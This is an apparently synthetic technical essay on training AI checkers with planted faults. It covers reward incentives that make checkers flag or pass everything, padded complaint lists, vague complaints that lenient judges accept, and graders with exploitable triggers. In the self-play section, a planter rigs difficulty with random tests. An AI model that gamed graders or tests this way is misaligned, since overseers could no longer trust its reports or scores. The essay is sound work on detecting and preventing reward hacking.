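If false alarms carry no penalty, an agent raises its expected score by flagging whenever there is any chance of a fault. With a penalty of 1, flagging helps only when the chance of a fault is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is above 90%. Including clean parents in the training set and penalizing false alarms therefore removes the incentive to flag everything.

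The rule still goes wrong if faults are much more common in training than in use, because the model's estimate of *p* depends partly on how common faults were in training. Suppose 75% of artifacts are faulty in training, but only 5% in ordinary use. The odds of a fault are then 3 to 1 in training and 1 to 19 in use, which differ by a factor of 3 × 19 = 57.

Suppose a warning sign appears in 30% of faulty artifacts and 10% of correct ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign triples the odds of a fault. In training, that makes the odds 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of a fault. In use, it makes them 3 to 19, or a 14% chance. A model trained with *c* = 1 that still applies its training odds in use will flag artifacts with the sign in both settings.

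| Faulty share in training | Flags if the evidence is more common in faulty work by a factor above | Chance of a fault in a borderline case, if 5% of work is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1/3 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 5% | 19 | 50% |

With 75% faulty training data, the model flags some artifacts even when the evidence mildly favours their being correct. Rewarding paired discrimination weights the two rates equally, so it has the same effect as training on equal numbers of mutants and clean parents with *c* = 1. This stops a model from gaining reward by flagging everything, but the model will still flag work that has little more than a 5% chance of being faulty.

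A trainer can correct for this by multiplying *c* by 57, so that the model flags only when the chance of a fault in training exceeds 98.3%. The trainer can also finish the training on mostly correct work, which made flags more reliable in He and colleagues' bug detectors. A capable model might adjust by itself if the prompt includes the fault rate.

### Training that leads a model to flag or pass everything

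In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained two small code models by reinforcement learning on short Python programs, half of them correct and half with one planted change that broke a test. A model could answer "correct", or answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails. Software ran that input on the program and on a reference solution, and accepted the "buggy" answer if the results differed.

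An accepted "buggy" answer earned *r*. An answer of "correct" always earned *b*, even on a buggy program, to imitate bugs that the available tests miss. Let *w* be the share of the model's inputs for buggy programs that really expose the bug, which was about 0.7 for both models before this training. Flagging then earns *p* × *w* × *r* on average, so it pays when

*p* > *b* ÷ (*w* × *r*).

The payoff ratio is *w* × *r* ÷ *b*. At a ratio of 3, flagging a program gives a higher expected score than passing it if the chance of a bug exceeds one third. Half the programs were buggy, so a model that couldn't tell which ones would score higher by flagging them all than by passing them all. At a ratio of 2, the two strategies would score the same. Below 1, passing would score higher even on a program that was certainly buggy.

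The results followed this pattern. After training at a ratio of 3, the models flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, which would score well if only catches were counted. But they accepted 45% and 52% of the correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they still accepted 79% and 78% of the correct programs. At 0.95, they flagged at most 3% of the buggy programs.

The incentive explains only part of this. No input can expose a bug in a correct program, so a false alarm was never rewarded, and a model that could tell correct programs from buggy ones had no incentive to raise one. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how far a training step on one program shifts the model's verdict on others. Steps on buggy programs shifted verdicts on correct programs almost as much as verdicts on other buggy programs. Rewarding catches therefore made the models more likely to answer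 "buggy" in general, and only the correct programs in the training set limited this. When the researchers trained one of the models on buggy programs alone, at a ratio of 1.25, it went from accepting 80% of correct programs to accepting none within 30 steps.

Multiplying *c* by 57 from the start risks the opposite collapse. A model that is rarely 98.3% sure of a fault will do best by passing nearly everything, and once it stops flagging, it has no successful flags to learn from. Bottman and Oblomkov found a partial remedy on a different task, in which a model had to decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules. They first trained the model with a reward that favoured the verdict needing evidence, then switched to a stingier one. The model then gave that verdict in 78% to 82% of the cases where the verdict was correct, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained with the stingier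 reward throughout. A trainer might similarly start with a small penalty for false alarms and raise it as the checker improves, but nobody seems to have tried this with planted faults. The code results also come from one run per setting, on models far smaller than those people now use.

A checker that has learned to pass everything may still be able to tell good work from bad. On an easier version of the same logic task, a simple classifier that read such models' internal activity scored 0.92 to 0.99 at separating the two, where 0.5 is guessing.

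### Padding the list of complaints

Longer lists of complaints score higher even without training, and rewarding an agent whenever any complaint matches a planted fault would probably make the lists longer still. The closest experiment studied explanations of decisions, so it supports this prediction only by analogy.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depended on some of ten features, such as the user's role. The rules were simple enough for software to work out exactly which features mattered, so the researchers could compute a true score that rewarded naming those features and penalised naming others. They then trained copies of the model with various flawed graders while tracking the true score.

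One flawed grader, the sufficiency grader, checked whether the features named in the explanation were enough to settle the decision. Another rewarded the share of relevant features that the explanation named, and this grader is the closest counterpart to counting caught faults. Neither penalized naming extra features. All the runs started at a true score of 0.731.

| Grader used in training | Grader's score at the end | True score at the end |
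|---|---|---|
| Exact (two runs) | Same as true score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency (first of two runs) | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Share of relevant features named | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The models had learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation named eight features when only three mattered. The explanations didn't become unusually wordy, so a length limit wouldn't have prevented this.

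Ten further runs with the sufficiency grader used different software, with some changes of model and settings. All ten ended below the matching run with the exact grader, seven of them by a clear margin. But the shortfall was smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference. So the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

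Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a penalty for irrelevant items. This is hard to do with planted faults, because a complaint that doesn't match the planted fault may describe a natural error in the same document. Penalising every unmatched complaint would teach the checker to ignore natural errors, the ones users care about. It is safer to penalise only complaints that a judge has found to be wrong, or complaints about parents that someone has inspected closely. F1 isn't a dependable substitute for a penalty. When the researchers tested their models on real access policies, the padding model had the highest F1 score, although about 30% of the features it named were irrelevant.

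Training could also teach a checker to write vague complaints if a judge model decides which complaints match the planted faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions while a second model graded each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

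Both graders tended to give credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, only implied the required point, or was just on the right topic. A judge this lenient might accept "the figure for South may be unreliable" as a match for the missing caveat about the offline counters in the bicycle report. A checker could then earn rewards by calling every figure unreliable.

### Recognising edited work and familiar faults

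A checker may also learn to recognise signs of editing. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a similar problem with natural errors, in a judge trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones in mathematics, code and logic. All the correct examples happened to come from Gemini, which writes at length, and all the incorrect ones from MiMo, which is terser, so the judge learned to go by length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful checking of the mathematics. Balancing the sources solved the problem. The account is brief and gives no figures, but the same thing could happen with planted faults if a model had rewritten every faulty document and none of the correct ones.

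The corresponding remedy is to add harmless rewrites of the clean parents to the training data. Classifiers like those McAleese and colleagues trained to spot tampering can then test whether any difference in style remains.

An agent that can see the original file can also find the planted bug by comparing the two versions. To prevent this, the software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* deletes each project's version history before the agent starts its repairs. The instructions for planting bugs also forbid comments that hint at the change and tell the planter to delete tests instead of commenting them out.

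Suppose the mutants carry no such traces, but all come from the 11 operators that Delcourt and colleagues used on class diagrams. A checker could learn to look only for the faults those operators produce, such as missing classes and reversed relationships. That is a real skill, but the score would overstate how well the checker checks diagrams. CriticGPT, for example, tended to omit errors that were rare among its planted bugs. The operators may also leave out whole kinds of natural error. In the bug collections that Sonwane and colleagues compared, bugs that an agent introduced by accident while adding features involved about 207 edited lines on average, while deliberately planted bugs involved fewer than 15.

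To measure this kind of learning, an experimenter can keep some operators out of training and compare the gains on the two groups. Suppose the catch rate rises from 55% to 90% on the operators used in training and from 50% to 60% on those held out. Most of the improvement is then specific to the training operators. Comparing only the final rates would be misleading if the held-out faults were harder to begin with. The experimenter should hold out whole kinds of fault, because a checker that has learned to catch only familiar kinds could still do well on new examples of them.

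Keeping the faults secret and replacing them regularly helps prevent a model from memorising particular faults or finding them online. It doesn't help against a checker that has learned the operators if the new faults come from the same operators. Fresh faults may also make for better training. In the Self-play SWE-RL study, an agent trained to repair a fixed collection of planted bugs did worse than one trained while new bugs were continually planted. That result concerns repair, though, and the second agent also learned from planting the bugs.

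### When one system plants the faults and catches them

A model can plant a steady supply of faults, but its reward can affect which faults it plants. If a developer reports how many faults an agent catches and the same agent plants them, planting easy faults raises the score. Models tend to plant easy faults even when they have no incentive to. In Self-play SWE-RL, a model told only to introduce bugs tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and training on these bugs gave the worst results of the three methods compared. Telling the model to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes worked better.

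In Self-play SWE-RL, one 32-billion-parameter model both plants bugs and repairs them. As the planter, it submits a bug, a set of tests that expose the bug, and a change that weakens those tests so that the bug goes unnoticed. As the repairer, it receives the faulty program and the tests that the planter removed or weakened, and must make all the tests pass.

Automatic checks reject invalid bugs before the repairer sees them. The tests must pass on the original program, and enough of them must fail with the bug in place, so a change with no visible effect doesn't count. The checks also restore each changed file separately, and each time at least one failing test must pass. This stops the planter from making a bug look complicated by editing unrelated files.

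The planter's reward discourages bugs that are trivial or impossible. Let *s* be the share of repair attempts that succeed, usually out of eight. The reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8 × *s* otherwise.

The planter receives a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the repairer fixes in one of eight attempts, 0.1 for one fixed in four, and −0.575 for one fixed in seven. The average reward is highest when each attempt has around a 20% chance of success. A lower chance makes it more likely that all eight attempts fail, which gives a reward of −0.8. At a 5% chance, this happens about two times in three.

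This formula mattered little, since agents did almost as well when the planter's reward depended only on passing the automatic checks. The researchers suspect that the planter learns very little about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number per bug. The evidence is therefore better for the automatic checks and the instructions to the planter than for the difficulty formula.

A clever enough planter could also defeat the formula. The paper describes a planter that writes a test which fails at random, so the planter can set the success rate and the repairer can't learn anything. If the rules forbid random tests, the planter can make the result depend on a scrambled version of the program's own text, which is just as unpredictable. It could also use one narrow kind of problem, such as multiplying long numbers, and adjust their length to keep the difficulty at the ideal level. The researchers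 present these strategies as theoretical possibilities, and advise basing the bugs on many real projects and keeping the planter close to its original instructions.

*SWE-growth* (2026) also uses a stronger "teacher" model, and measures how much more often the teacher fixes a planted bug than the student being trained. For one project, training the planter led to a bug that the teacher fixed in all four attempts and the student in two. In principle, this comparison should also reveal the random test, since the teacher would do no better on it than the student. An agent trained with this method solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, 2.8 percentage points more than one trained by self-play without a teacher.

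Both methods train models to repair bugs, so they provide only indirect evidence about checking. The repairer knows that the program contains a bug and can see which tests fail, and it can't raise a false alarm. Training a checker this way would have to include programs without bugs, just as Chen and colleagues included error-free examples when they trained a critic of mathematical reasoning.

A test that plants faults would also have to confirm that each planted change is a real fault, because a harmless change gets past a checker by giving it nothing to find. The prompt for Chang and colleagues' mutant-writing agent forbids changes that leave the program's behaviour the same, but the software checks only that a mutant compiles, so a harmless mutant would count as a success for the agent.

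When a model learns from its own verdicts without any outside check, its standards can drift. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own earlier judgements. It accepted less in each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the material hadn't changed.

### Graders that make mistakes

Even an honest experimenter will reward some wrong answers, because some mutants are harmless, some parents are faulty, and the matching program makes errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of reinforcement learning with imperfect graders, mostly on mathematics and code, and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

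Random errors mostly slow the learning down. In theory, the speed is proportional to

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected),

and the model learns the wrong thing if *J* is negative. In one study, reversing the grader's verdicts on 40% of the questions, which gives a *J* of 0.2, lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Some models are much less robust, and another one collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

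Grading errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In a set of arithmetic tasks, a grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. This happens only if the model can find the trigger and the trigger works often enough. A similar loophole that worked only half the time had no such effect.

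The same distinction probably applies to planted faults. If 3% of the changes are harmless and have nothing in common, they should do little damage in training. But if nearly all of them come from one operator that swaps two steps of a plan, the checker would earn a reward every time it flagged a plan with steps in an unusual order, and it would learn to object to good plans. Experimenters preparing training data should therefore check which operators the harmless changes come from, as well as how many there are.

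Gupta and Joshi report that no study has yet examined how grader errors affect training on agents' work. They also report that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

### Testing the grader first

A trainer can look for exploitable errors in a grader before training begins. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately careless graders for mathematics, tool calls and code. These accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers in the test sets, respectively, while stricter versions accepted none. On the mathematics grader, a simple search through a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all 100. Rewording the wrong answers didn't get rid of the exploits.

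On a set of 40 correct and 60 wrong answers, the stricter of two existing open-source mathematics graders accepted none of the wrong answers, while the other accepted 10. The stricter one also failed to read 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for the other. It accepted all 40 correct answers, but it might reject correct ones in a format that the set didn't include.

To test a grader for planted faults, the experimenter can write several reviews of the same mutant: one that identifies the fault, one that is vague, one that lists every conceivable problem, and one that finds nothing. The grader should score each of these correctly, along with similar reviews of the clean parent. Arunkumar and colleagues used this kind of test to measure how often a grader scores the worse of two answers higher. Their sufficiency grader did so about 21% of the time. A grader that scored only the final decision,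 not the explanation, did no better than chance, and the model learned almost nothing when trained with it. The test predicted what kind of problem a grader would cause, but not how large the problem would be.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary training too. Before training, Zhang measured how easily wrong programs passed each task's tests. This measure correlated at 0.80 with how much wrong code later earned a reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of the rewarded wrong code.

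### Keeping natural errors in reserve

Even a good test beforehand can't find every loophole, and the training record may not reveal the ones it missed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a grader that never rejects a correct answer. Such a grader can give identical verdicts in two situations, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. The model receives the same rewards in both and changes in the same way, so the records look alike. No monitor that sees only these records can tell the situations apart, and no correction based on them can be sure to reduce the wrong answers without also reducing the right ones.

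Outside information about which accepted answers are correct removes this limit. In experiments that included a language model, Moya and colleagues used correct labels for some of the accepted answers to adjust the training, and the share of correct answers rose instead of falling. The equivalent for a fault-catching score is to have people read a sample of the rewarded reviews and decide whether each one really found the fault.

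That sample can expose a lenient grader, but it can't show whether the planted faults resemble natural ones. To check that, the developer needs a reserve of natural errors, along with correct work from the same source, that the checker never trains on. The reserve loses its value if the developer uses it too often. Suppose 20 versions of a checker would each catch 70% of natural errors in the long run, and the developer tests them all on the same 100 errors and keeps the one that scores highest. Luck alone could make that version appear to catch as many as 79%. The inflation will usually be smaller, because the versions tend to catch and miss the same errors, but the risk is a reason to keep a separate set of errors for the final test.
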